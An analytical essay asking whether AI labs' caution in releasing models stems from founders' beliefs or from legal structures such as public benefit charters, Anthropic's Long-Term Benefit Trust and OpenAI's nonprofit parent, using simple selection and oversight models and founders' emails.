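# Founder Beliefs and Legal Form as Explanations of Why Some AI Labs Hold Back Models

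## Labs, legal forms and what counts as caution in releasing models

A handful of companies, usually called labs, build the most capable AI models. A lab normally wants to sell access to a finished model quickly, because a leading model earns money and rivals soon catch up. But labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have sometimes postponed the launch of a finished model, limited it to a few chosen users or kept it to themselves, citing its dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a mission-bound form, a legal structure that gives a stated public purpose some standing against profit, and people often credit this structure for the restraint.

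A lab's legal form may get credit for caution that comes from its founders' beliefs. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks and decides not to release it. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the company's board, which might explain the decision. But the people who run Anthropic also founded it, and they set up the trust because they already worried about where AI was heading, so they might have made the same decision without it.

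### The legal forms

Every corporation has a charter, also called a certificate of incorporation, which its founders file with a state government. The charter fixes the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes that each class carries. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire and fire the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. (OpenAI has also published a document called its Charter, but that is a statement of principles. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of it while working at OpenAI, Time reported in May 2024.)

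A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have to weigh more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that shareholders would find it harder to sue a PBC board for putting safety ahead of profit, but that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board for neglecting the mission. He called the form "a flexibility, not a mandate", meaning that directors may hold back a model at shareholders' expense but don't have to.

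A nonprofit parent chooses the directors of the company it oversees. The nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board must serve a charitable purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. In a reorganization in October 2025, that business became a PBC controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains. The Foundation still described itself as controlling the company when it announced a new director in September 2026. It owns only about 26% of the equity, so its control rests on its right to appoint and remove directors. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces that right to an agreement with California's attorney general. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought OpenAI's earlier restructuring plan, says that only the nonprofit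 can hire directors but describes its power to fire them as "non-exclusive", which means somebody else can also dismiss a director whom the Foundation would like to keep.

Anthropic instead uses a purpose trust, whose trustees hold property to further a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which is worth very little as an investment but carries the right to elect some of Anthropic's directors. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue trustees for neglecting their job, so the law has to let someone else do it. Anthropic's trust agreement gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. It isn't obvious that either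 would sue to make the trustees stricter about safety.

Supervoting shares carry extra votes, so a founder can sell most of a company and still control it. This control isn't tied to a mission. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of those 10 carries ten votes, the founder has 100 votes against 90 for everyone else, or about 53%. Alphabet, Google's parent, has such shares. Its co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in April 2026, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61%, according to a shareholder proposal against the arrangement, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

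Elon Musk's position is stronger still at SpaceX, which bought his lab xAI early in 2026. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that he held 85.1% of the votes before the company sold shares to the public, and SpaceX's *S-1/A* states that his Class B shares elect a majority of the board. Fortune (2026) reported that he can be removed as chief executive only by a vote of those shares, so he cannot be fired without his own consent.

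Anthropic's founders hold a single Class F share through a jointly owned company. It has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares exist. Anthropic's legal form therefore protects the founders from the other shareholders, while also letting outsiders choose most of the directors.

### Who decides on a release

None of these legal forms determines who decides whether to release a model. In most companies, management decides whether to launch a product. The board can object and, as a last resort, replace the chief executive, but it doesn't usually approve individual launches.

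OpenAI has a written procedure for deciding whether to release a model. As Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal group assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. If he is right, trustees who disliked a planned launch would have to work through the directors they elect, and those directors through the chief executive.

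### The main labs in late 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI labs on safety, lists Google DeepMind and Meta as ordinary for-profit companies. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, also chose a regular for-profit structure (Business Day, September 2024). SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026).

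| Lab | Legal form | Who controls the votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, publicly traded since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of seven directors; the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors | Anthropic; Stokel-Walker |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit parent | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes directors | Stokel-Walker; OpenAI Foundation |
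| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit | Page and Brin, with 52.7% of Alphabet's votes between them (April 2026) | Alphabet; Future of Life Institute |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit | Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its 2026 share offering | Axios; SpaceX |
| Meta | Ordinary for-profit | Zuckerberg, with more than 61% | PRI; Future of Life Institute |
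| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary for-profit (2024 report) | Not public; the company is privately held | Business Day |

Founders control most of these companies, so founder control can't be what sets Anthropic apart from Meta, though the trust might be. Google DeepMind is hard to fit into any argument about founders, since Page and Brin founded Google and not DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Companies also change their legal forms. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation, that state's rough equivalent of a PBC, from April 2023 until May 2024, when it dropped the status without announcing it.

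### Measuring release caution

Release caution here means delaying, restricting, staging or withholding a finished model because of its risks, at some cost to the lab. It consists of acts that an outsider can at least partly observe:

- Withholding: the lab finishes a model and does not offer it to outside users.
- Delay: the lab releases the model later than it could have.
- Restricted access: the lab admits only users it has chosen, such as firms that defend computer networks.
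- Staged release: the lab starts with a small group or a weaker version, and widens access as it learns how people use the model.
- Testing that holds up a launch: the product is otherwise ready, and the lab waits for safety results.

The phrase "because of its risks" is hard to apply. Let $t_1$ be the day the lab released the model and $t_0$ the day it would have released the same model had it ignored the risks. The safety delay is $t_1 - t_0$. The release date $t_1$ is public, but nobody outside the lab can observe $t_0$, and people inside may disagree about it because software schedules slip for many reasons.

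A delayed release is informative about a lab's caution when a lab with no interest in safety would have launched. A lab that is short of computing power to serve customers, or whose model still has bugs, would wait anyway and loses nothing by calling the wait a safety measure. Israel told Time that there is "a very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model, but that more time for testing gives the lab more confidence that a launch is safe. If a model would earn $50 million a month (an invented figure), its maker forgoes $100 million during a two-month delay. The final loss is smaller if customers buy later, and larger if they sign with a rival and stay there.

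Even a restriction that clearly concerns safety may not be the lab's own idea. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", then opened it to the public on July 9, which would count on the list above as restricted access followed by a wider stage. But Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that the US government had asked for the limited preview to assess the model's capabilities, and had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models. A lab's compliance with its government is weak evidence about its own caution, and even weaker evidence about the influence of its trust or nonprofit parent.

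Marketing can also lead a lab to restrict a release, since a short list of early users or a warning that the model is dangerous makes the product look powerful and sought after. Outsiders hear about the models a lab announces it is holding back, but may never hear about one it quietly shelved, so counting public announcements will overrate labs that talk about their caution.

By late July 2026, SSI had raised more than $7 billion and released no notable model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The lack of releases could reflect restraint or unfinished research. The definition doesn't count it as release caution unless SSI is known to have had a finished model to withhold, and SSI had not shown that it had one. A month later, outsiders had little to go on beyond speculation that a first product was close,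 reported in Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

### Stated beliefs and costly choices

The same problem comes up with founders, whose statements about risk are easy to find and easy to make. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may get, with safeguards required before each step up. They may well mean it, but the proposal requires little of OpenAI until other labs sign and the limit starts to constrain its models, and an executive who believed none of it could have made the same proposal. Safe Superintelligence promises on its website to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, which almost any lab would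 happily promise.

A choice that involves a sacrifice or risk for the founder is better evidence of what the founder believes. Economists call preferences inferred from such choices revealed preferences, and one can speak of revealed beliefs in the same way. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI. Time reported that when they started the company in 2021, they ignored venture capitalists' standard advice not to experiment with a company's structure, because they thought AI might be powerful enough to need new kinds of governance. This was a risk, though it is hard to say how large. By May 2024, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year.

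The founders' theory of business makes the inference harder. According to Morley and colleagues, they believe that safety and commercial success go together. A founder who believes this expects caution to be profitable eventually, for example by earning customers' trust, so holding back a model does not necessarily show a willingness to give up much profit for safety. SSI's founders have gone without product revenue since 2024, but their investors have covered the cost.

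The explanation also becomes circular if the only sign that founders are cautious is that their lab holds back models, because "cautious founders hold back models" is then true by definition. The choice of a mission-bound legal form can't be the only sign either, because belief and form would then always vary together, and no comparison between labs could show which of them mattered. Evidence of what founders gave up before the release in question, such as a job they left over safety or an investment they refused, can help avoid both problems if it is separate from their choice of legal form.

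### The two explanations

According to the selection explanation, founders who already fear the risks of AI both choose a mission-bound legal form and hold back dangerous models. The form and the caution are correlated because those fears cause both, a pattern statisticians call confounding, and the form itself may have no effect on caution.

According to the constraint explanation, a lab's legal form makes it more cautious than its leaders alone would be, so the same leaders would release more models, or release them sooner, if the lab had no trust or nonprofit parent.

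## The case that founders' beliefs explain both the legal form and the caution

According to the selection explanation, fear of AI makes founders more likely both to choose a mission-bound form and to hold back risky models. If this is true, mission-bound labs will hold back more models than ordinary companies, even if no trustee or nonprofit director ever changes a decision.

Founders' beliefs could plausibly explain both the legal form and the caution. A founder who thinks a model could help someone start an epidemic will worry about investors pushing for a launch, and may well look for a legal form that limits their influence. One who expects AI to make a lot of money and do little harm has no obvious reason to let outsiders choose the board. Founders' fears can also affect a release directly, regardless of the charter, because managers usually decide on launches and founders still manage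 both Anthropic and OpenAI.

No author seems to have made this argument about AI labs in full, but several have made parts of it. It is a case of the general argument about confounding, which applies whenever people choose the thing whose effect someone wants to measure. In the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Fan and Nguyen identify AI safety as the rationale offered for OpenAI's pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit, which is close to the claim that founders' beliefs explain the legal form. An online essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argues that Anthropic has never publicly shown that its trust could do anything stockholders dislike. If the trust is powerless, any restraint at Anthropic probably comes from something else.

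When Zachary Robinson left Anthropic's trust, he said in a statement the company published that he was grateful it remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". He also praised the trustees, and people rarely criticize an organization in a farewell message. But the trust exists partly in case the leaders stop caring about the mission, and even one of its trustees took comfort that they still cared.

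### How a gap appears when the form does nothing

In an invented example, 20 labs each finish the same number of risky models. Ten labs have cautious founders, and eight of those choose a mission-bound legal form. The other 10 have less cautious founders, and two of those do too. Cautious founders hold back 60% of their risky models and the others hold back 20%, whatever the lab's form.

| | Mission-bound form | Ordinary form |
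|---|---|---|
| Cautious founders | 8 labs, 60% held back | 2 labs, 60% held back |
| Other founders | 2 labs, 20% held back | 8 labs, 20% held back |
| All labs | 52% held back | 28% held back |

Someone who knows the labs' legal forms but not their founders' beliefs sees only the bottom row. Mission-bound labs hold back 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52% of their risky models, while ordinary companies hold back 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. Legal form causes none of this difference of 24 percentage points, because each of the upper rows has the same rate in both columns. Without those rows, it would be natural to credit the trusts and nonprofit boards with the difference.

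In general, let $r_C$ be the share of risky models that cautious founders hold back and $r_O$ the share that other founders hold back. Let $p_M$ be the share of mission-bound labs that have cautious founders, and $p_N$ the same share among ordinary companies. A mission-bound lab then holds back, on average, $r_O + p_M(r_C - r_O)$, and an ordinary company holds back $r_O + p_N(r_C - r_O)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the spurious gap:

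$$(r_C - r_O)(p_M - p_N) = 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

The first factor is the effect of founders' beliefs on releases, and the second is the difference between the two legal forms in how common cautious founders are. Selection makes mission-bound labs look more careful only if both are above zero. If cautious founders were equally common under both forms, selection would explain none of the difference in caution, even if founders' beliefs decided every release.

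The legal form may also have its own effect. If it raises the share of models held back by the same amount $f$ at every mission-bound lab, the observed gap is $f + (r_C - r_O)(p_M - p_N)$. With the numbers above, the second term is 24 points, so the form would account for 16 points of a 40-point gap and none of a 24-point gap.

Nobody knows any of these quantities for real labs, and there are far too few labs to estimate them. But one can check whether founders chose their legal forms because of their beliefs about AI, which would make $p_M$ larger than $p_N$. Anthropic and OpenAI both have fairly detailed founding histories.

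### Anthropic's choices in 2021 and 2023

Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2021. Dario Amodei told Time that markets handle many things very well, but that AI has externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside the deal. He listed the risk of models acting autonomously, threats to national security and damage to the economy, and said he wanted a company equipped to deal with them.

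The company gave a fuller version of this reasoning when it announced its trust. Anthropic argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the public has no contract with it and can't charge it for the harm it does. It argued that a board that answers only to stockholders will therefore neglect the public more as the externalities grow. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before, possibly including threats to humanity as a whole, and thought that laws and social norms had not caught up.

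This argument uses a belief about AI to justify a legal form, as the first claim requires. Anyone who believes that a bad launch could hurt millions of people who never bought the product has a reason to set up a PBC and also a reason to delay the launch. Anthropic connects the two when it gives whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of a decision in which a PBC's directors may weigh externalities. Brian Israel, then its general counsel, told Time that the company did not want to be "railroaded" into launching a model that it wasn't sure was safe.

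The founders did not think PBC status was enough. It lets directors consider the public, but it doesn't make them answer to anyone except stockholders. In 2021, the documents for Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, and its board searched for a year for suitable members. The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023.

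Morley and colleagues attribute the trust to the founders' "deep commitment" to social good and their belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. They were Anthropic's outside lawyers and were unlikely to criticize their client's motives, so the timing is better evidence. The founders planned for outside overseers two years before Anthropic sold its first chatbot, so they weren't repairing the company's reputation after a bad release, and no regulator had told them to do it.

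The dates also support the selection explanation. Anthropic reportedly held back a version of Claude in 2022, but the trust didn't elect its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. Directors chosen by the trust are the part of the structure that gets most of the credit for caution, and they can't have caused any before then. Anthropic was already a PBC in 2022, so the episode doesn't rule out an effect of PBC status.

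Founders can also pass on their beliefs through the people they choose to oversee them. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic picked its trust's first five trustees, and that trustees now choose their own successors but have to consult the company's directors and chief executive. One of the first five was Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* uses the term "Alignment Champions" for third parties, like OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust, that hold control because of their commitment to safety and ethics. Research on boards in other industries gives some reason to expect founders to pick people who agree with them, and the more closely these people agree with the founders, the less often they will have cause to overrule them. A cautious lab with satisfied trustees is therefore what one would expect if the founders alone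 were responsible for the caution.

The case would be stronger with evidence of the founders' beliefs that doesn't come from the legal form. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic and have committed to donating 80% of their wealth. This expensive pledge suggests that they want more than personal riches, but it is weaker evidence that they fear AI. Someone who plans to give away a fortune can still want it to be as large as possible, which is a reason to release models.

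### OpenAI's choices from 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders left a more candid record. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, later sued the company, and many of the founders' emails became public in the litigation. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit. Each side chose emails that supported its case, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit.

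In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide how to use it when that wasn't obvious. Researchers could become rich, but their pay wouldn't depend on what they built, so they would have less reason to cut corners.

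That November Altman wrote again, with a plan for a Delaware nonprofit. Its bylaws would state that any technology that might endanger humanity "has to get consent of the Board to be released", and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This email is the closest thing in either lab's history to direct evidence that the same worry about AI led a founder to propose both a nonprofit and a check on dangerous releases. It was only a plan, and it doesn't prove that the final bylaws contained such a rule.

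Altman wanted the board to hold the check, and he wanted it in writing. He would have needed neither if he had thought the founders' good intentions were enough. This causes some trouble for the selection explanation, because at least one founder seems to have expected the legal form itself to make a difference.

Musk answered the same day that the structure didn't "seem optimal" and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. He was no less worried about AI than Altman. In April 2016 he described AI as a double-edged sword and said OpenAI was created to spread control of it widely. So two founders with similar fears preferred different forms, and Musk now runs xAI inside an ordinary for-profit. The first claim can only describe a tendency, with exceptions such as the two cautious founders in the example who chose an ordinary company.

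**Fears that point towards openness.** The early emails fit less well with the second claim, that founders' beliefs explain the caution. OpenAI's founders worried about dangerous AI, but they worried at least as much about Google having AI to itself. The remedy for that is to share the technology, so the belief that led them to a nonprofit was also a reason to release more. In his December 2015 draft of the launch announcement, Musk described OpenAI's philosophy as spreading AI "as broadly as possible", and Altman kept the phrase in his version.

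But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the other founders that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Two months later Greg Brockman acknowledged in a draft answer to a magazine's fact-checker that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology.

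Caution had become written policy at OpenAI by April 2018, when Altman sent Musk a draft of its Charter. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These commitments required no sacrifice from OpenAI in 2018, since nobody was close to AGI. But the sequence shows that "worried about AI" is too vague a description of a founder, because fear of a monopoly and fear of an accident can both lead to a nonprofit, while only fear of an accident leads directly to holding models back.

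**Why the nonprofit survived 2017.** OpenAI's founders did not at first defend the nonprofit form when it became inconvenient, although one would expect them to if it expressed their beliefs. In 2017 they realized how much computing power they would need. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and believed that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. In July, Brockman reported that he, Musk and Sutskever all doubted that a nonprofit was still the right structure. In September, Musk had a PBC registered in Delaware as OpenAI's proposed new form.

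The plan failed because the founders could not agree on who would control the company. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him, "absolute control is extremely important to you," and said he might become the dictator of AGI. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this as a power struggle over who would lead the lab. Musk replied that they could either start something of their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding the lab until they committed themselves. The next day Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

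OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2018 partly because its founders had quarreled and its main donor had threatened to leave. Money was another reason. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the other founders, passed on Altman's view that another donor might give much more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The two sides still dispute how sincere everyone was. In court, Musk's lawyers cited Brockman's private diary from November 2017 as evidence that Musk's co-founders secretly had other plans. OpenAI counters in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk never treated the lab as an independent nonprofit and had asked its researchers to help fix Tesla's self-driving software.

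Beliefs did play some part. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in the same email that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions, and that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms for that reason. They then risked losing Musk and his money because they thought that no one person should control AGI. Their willingness to take that risk reveals a belief about concentrated power, but it is little evidence of whether they would delay a product.

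When OpenAI added its for-profit business in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI explained that it had not raised enough as a nonprofit but had feared that becoming an ordinary for-profit would mean giving up its mission. The cap looks like a compromise between belief and the need for money, and it is hard to say which counted for more.

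Anthropic and OpenAI are also not independent cases, unlike the 20 labs in the example, which each chose a legal form separately. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, and one of them had written most of OpenAI's Charter. It isn't surprising that people from the same small group reached similar conclusions about AI and put them into a legal form. Their choices are evidence that beliefs lead to mission-bound forms, but they are closer to one observation than two.

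According to Time, working at OpenAI made Anthropic's founders want to do things differently, and they chose a company with stockholders and a trust over a nonprofit parent. A founder's beliefs about AI may explain why a lab has a legal form that binds it to a mission without explaining which form it has.

### Other motives for choosing a mission-bound form

Founders can have reasons for choosing a mission-bound form that have nothing to do with fear of AI. This matters for the selection explanation, because choosing a form that appeals to everybody is weak evidence of what a founder believes. Brockman set out several such reasons in an email to Musk in January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool" was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it the lab should try to remain a nonprofit, give governments advice they could trust, and have people see it as serving the public. He also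 wrote that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, so he evidently believed in the mission as well as seeing how useful it was.

The founders were concerned with recruitment from the beginning. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and on launch day he called recruitment "our most important consideration". Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had hired, and quoted a team member who thought DeepMind lacked "'do the right thing' on their side". A good cause helped OpenAI make up for the higher pay its rivals could offer.

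Whether the legal form helped with recruiting is less clear. A nonprofit cannot offer researchers shares in itself, and Lawfare warns that this form may make it harder to attract the best of them. In 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI lost people over pay and almost nothing else. A founder who cared only about hiring could have announced a noble mission and kept an ordinary company with stock options, so the recruiting motive explains the founders' talk about the mission better than it explains the nonprofit.

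Reassuring officials is a more plausible motive for adopting PBC status. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, argues that labs adopt it to signal that their mission comes before money, and that regulators are one of the main audiences. This is an investor's reading, not testimony from founders. But labs can expect outsiders to notice their legal form, since the Future of Life Institute's assessment of them (2025) has a separate indicator for company structure and mandate.

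Sometimes officials insist on oversight, as California's attorney general did in the agreement behind the OpenAI Foundation's power over directors. In such cases, the legal form is better evidence of the official's beliefs than of the founders'. If officials or donors demanded the strictest forms from the founders they trusted least, cautious founders would be rarer in mission-bound labs and $p_M - p_N$ would be negative. A simple comparison of labs would then understate how useful the forms are.

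The need for money usually pulls founders away from the strictest legal forms. The cost of computing drove OpenAI's founders to look for investors in 2017. Anthropic's founders chose a form that could sell shares from the start. According to Morley and colleagues, they wanted to commit the company to safety while still making profits for investors. When Anthropic created the trust's special shares during a funding round, it also gave investors from that round onward the right to fill a board seat. Investors were willing to accept the trust as part of this package.

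The remaining motive, control, is the most damaging to the selection explanation. A PBC charter protects whoever runs the company as well as protecting the public from shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this for Ortutay with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, so rejecting him would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Gadinis said a public benefit charter is meant to prevent that situation. Founders who simply like being in charge would also find such protection attractive. Musk registered a PBC for OpenAI in the same month that he demanded control of it.

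Anthropic's founders also kept considerable control. In its October 2026 filing, Anthropic said it would issue them the Class F share, which carries a narrow majority of the general vote, immediately before completing its public offering. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the company's explanation that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects the founders largely to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders may be the best stewards, but the company's explanation is little evidence of this, because founders who cared only about staying in charge would have given the same one.

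These motives shrink the spurious gap. Suppose eight of the 10 cautious founders among the 20 labs still choose a mission-bound form, but recruitment, regulators and control now lead six of the other 10 to choose it as well. Eight of the 14 mission-bound labs (57%) then have cautious founders, as do two of the six ordinary companies (33%). The difference between the shares falls from 0.6 to 0.24, and the spurious gap falls from 24 points to 0.4 × 0.24, or just under 10. If mission-bound labs still held back 24 points more than the rest, selection would explain less than half of that gap.

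### What a mixed choice reveals

A defender of the selection explanation can accept all this and reply that founders' motives matter less than the limits they accepted. Someone who wants only the reputation has easier ways to get it. Google put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in its 2004 prospectus, Ortutay notes, but the motto had no legal force. Founders who go further and give other people the right to choose the board have accepted a risk that Google's founders did not, whatever their motives.

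The reply is good when the legal form would be harder on a careless founder than on a cautious one. A person who never drinks can sign a pledge of abstinence without giving anything up, but a heavy drinker can't. The signature is therefore strong evidence of the signer's drinking habits, even though it doesn't change how much the non-drinker drinks. On the selection explanation, a trust or a nonprofit parent is a pledge of this kind.

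Suppose two labs will each finish 10 risky models, and each model would earn $50 million. A strict legal form would force either lab to hold back at least six, but it would also bring advantages worth $100 million, such as easier hiring and friendlier officials. The cautious lab would have held back six models anyway, so the form costs it nothing and it adopts it. The other lab would have held back only two. Under the form it would have to hold back four more and lose $200 million, so it stays an ordinary company. The cautious lab may have adopted the form purely for the $100 million, but the two labs still chose differently because their beliefs differ.

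If the advantages grow to $300 million, both labs adopt the form, and it no longer shows which founders are cautious. The same happens if the form doesn't force anyone to hold anything back, because the careless lab can then get the advantages without giving anything up. A legal form is a good sign of founders' beliefs only if its restrictions deter careless founders more than its side benefits attract them.

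In the example, selection explains the whole difference between the two labs, because the strict form changes nothing at the lab that adopts it. But this doesn't show that legal forms do nothing. The strict form sorts founders so well only because it would have forced the careless lab to hold back four more models. If no form could bind anyone, careless founders would have no reason to avoid the strict one, and there would be much less selection to explain the gap.

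By this standard, PBC status is weak evidence about the founders who choose it, since even xAI had a similar status for about a year. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test for Anthropic comes if the public benefit "becomes costly", and nobody is bound to pass that test by PBC status alone. Anthropic's trust is stronger evidence, because a founder who intended to ignore safety would be taking a risk by letting people like Christiano elect most of the board. The size of that risk depends on how easily the founders could take that power back.

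OpenAI's original nonprofit form gave up more potential investment than the other choices because it ruled out shareholders. It is good evidence of what the founders believed in 2015, when they thought they could do without investors, but weaker evidence of what they believed two years later, after they had seen the price of the hardware.

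## The case that trusts, boards and charters add restraint

The constraint explanation is true only if a trust or a nonprofit board changes at least some release decisions. A simple calculation shows when it could, and why outsiders might not notice.

### When overseers change a decision

Suppose releasing a finished AI model would bring a lab a commercial gain $G$ and cause an expected harm $H$ (the size of the possible harm times its probability). Let $w_L$ be the weight the lab's leaders put on each unit of harm, and $w_O$ the weight its overseers put on it. The leaders want to release the model when $G > w_L H$. The overseers block the release when $G < w_O H$.

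Suppose launching a model has a gain of 10 and an expected harm of 4. Leaders who give harm a weight of 2 count it as 8, which is less than the gain, so they want to launch. Overseers who give harm a weight of 3 count it as 12 and block the launch. If the leaders' weight rises to 3, they hold the model back themselves, and the overseers' unchanged power to block it no longer affects the outcome.

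In general, the overseers change the outcome only when $w_L < G/H < w_O$. The table shows the outcomes when the expected harm is 4 and the overseers' weight is 3.

| Leaders' weight | Commercial gain | Leaders alone | Leaders with overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Release | Hold back |
| 3 | 10 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 2.6 | 10 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 2.6 | 11 | Release | Hold back |
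| 2.6 | 13 | Release | Release |

While its leaders are cautious, a lab with powerful overseers behaves the same as a lab with none. The difference appears only when less cautious leaders take over or when commercial pressure rises, for example because a rival is about to launch and there is more to gain from launching first. The fact that a trust has never stopped anything is therefore weak evidence against the view that trusts add restraint, since the leaders may not have tried anything it would have stopped.

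The last row is less comforting because when the gain reaches 13, the overseers want to launch too. Overseers who don't share in the lab's profits may be harder to tempt, which is a reason to keep trustees from owning stock. But overseers who care less about harm than the leaders will never block a launch the leaders want, however much legal power they have.

### How a legal form could affect a launch

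The mildest way a legal form can help is by permitting directors to forgo profit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors of a PBC meet their duties to stockholders if their balancing decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that delayed a dangerous model to test it would face little legal risk under that standard.

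This permission may add little, because courts already defer to careful, unconflicted decisions by the boards of ordinary companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that scholars consider PBCs nearly redundant for this reason. But it also describes an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that directors chase profit partly because they think the law requires it. If Hart and Zingales are right, a PBC charter could make a board more cautious just by correcting this mistaken belief.

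Permission doesn't help if the directors don't want to use it, so it matters who chooses them. When it announced its trust, Anthropic pointed out that stockholders can remove and sue an ordinary company's directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. The trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, which gives them a different group of people to please. Brian Israel, then the company's general counsel, told Time that these directors still owe duties to stockholders, and Time concluded that they would face much the same incentives as the rest of the board. Time's conclusion seems too strong, because two directors with identical legal duties can still behave differently if one needs investors' votes to keep the job and the other needs the trustees'.

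Power over directors is a clumsy way to stop a particular launch, though. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust can't determine directors' or managers' everyday decisions, and that trustees who disagree would have to go to the effort of removing directors. By the time they did, customers might have been using the model for months.

A committee with power over releases can act sooner. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's SSC can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it doesn't have to catch management breaking a rule. But if the committee does nothing, the release goes ahead. Sam Altman's 2015 plan for OpenAI would have required the board's consent before anyone released a dangerous technology, so inaction by the board would have stopped the release. This difference could matter a lot, because part-time overseers who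 are unsure what to think will often do nothing.

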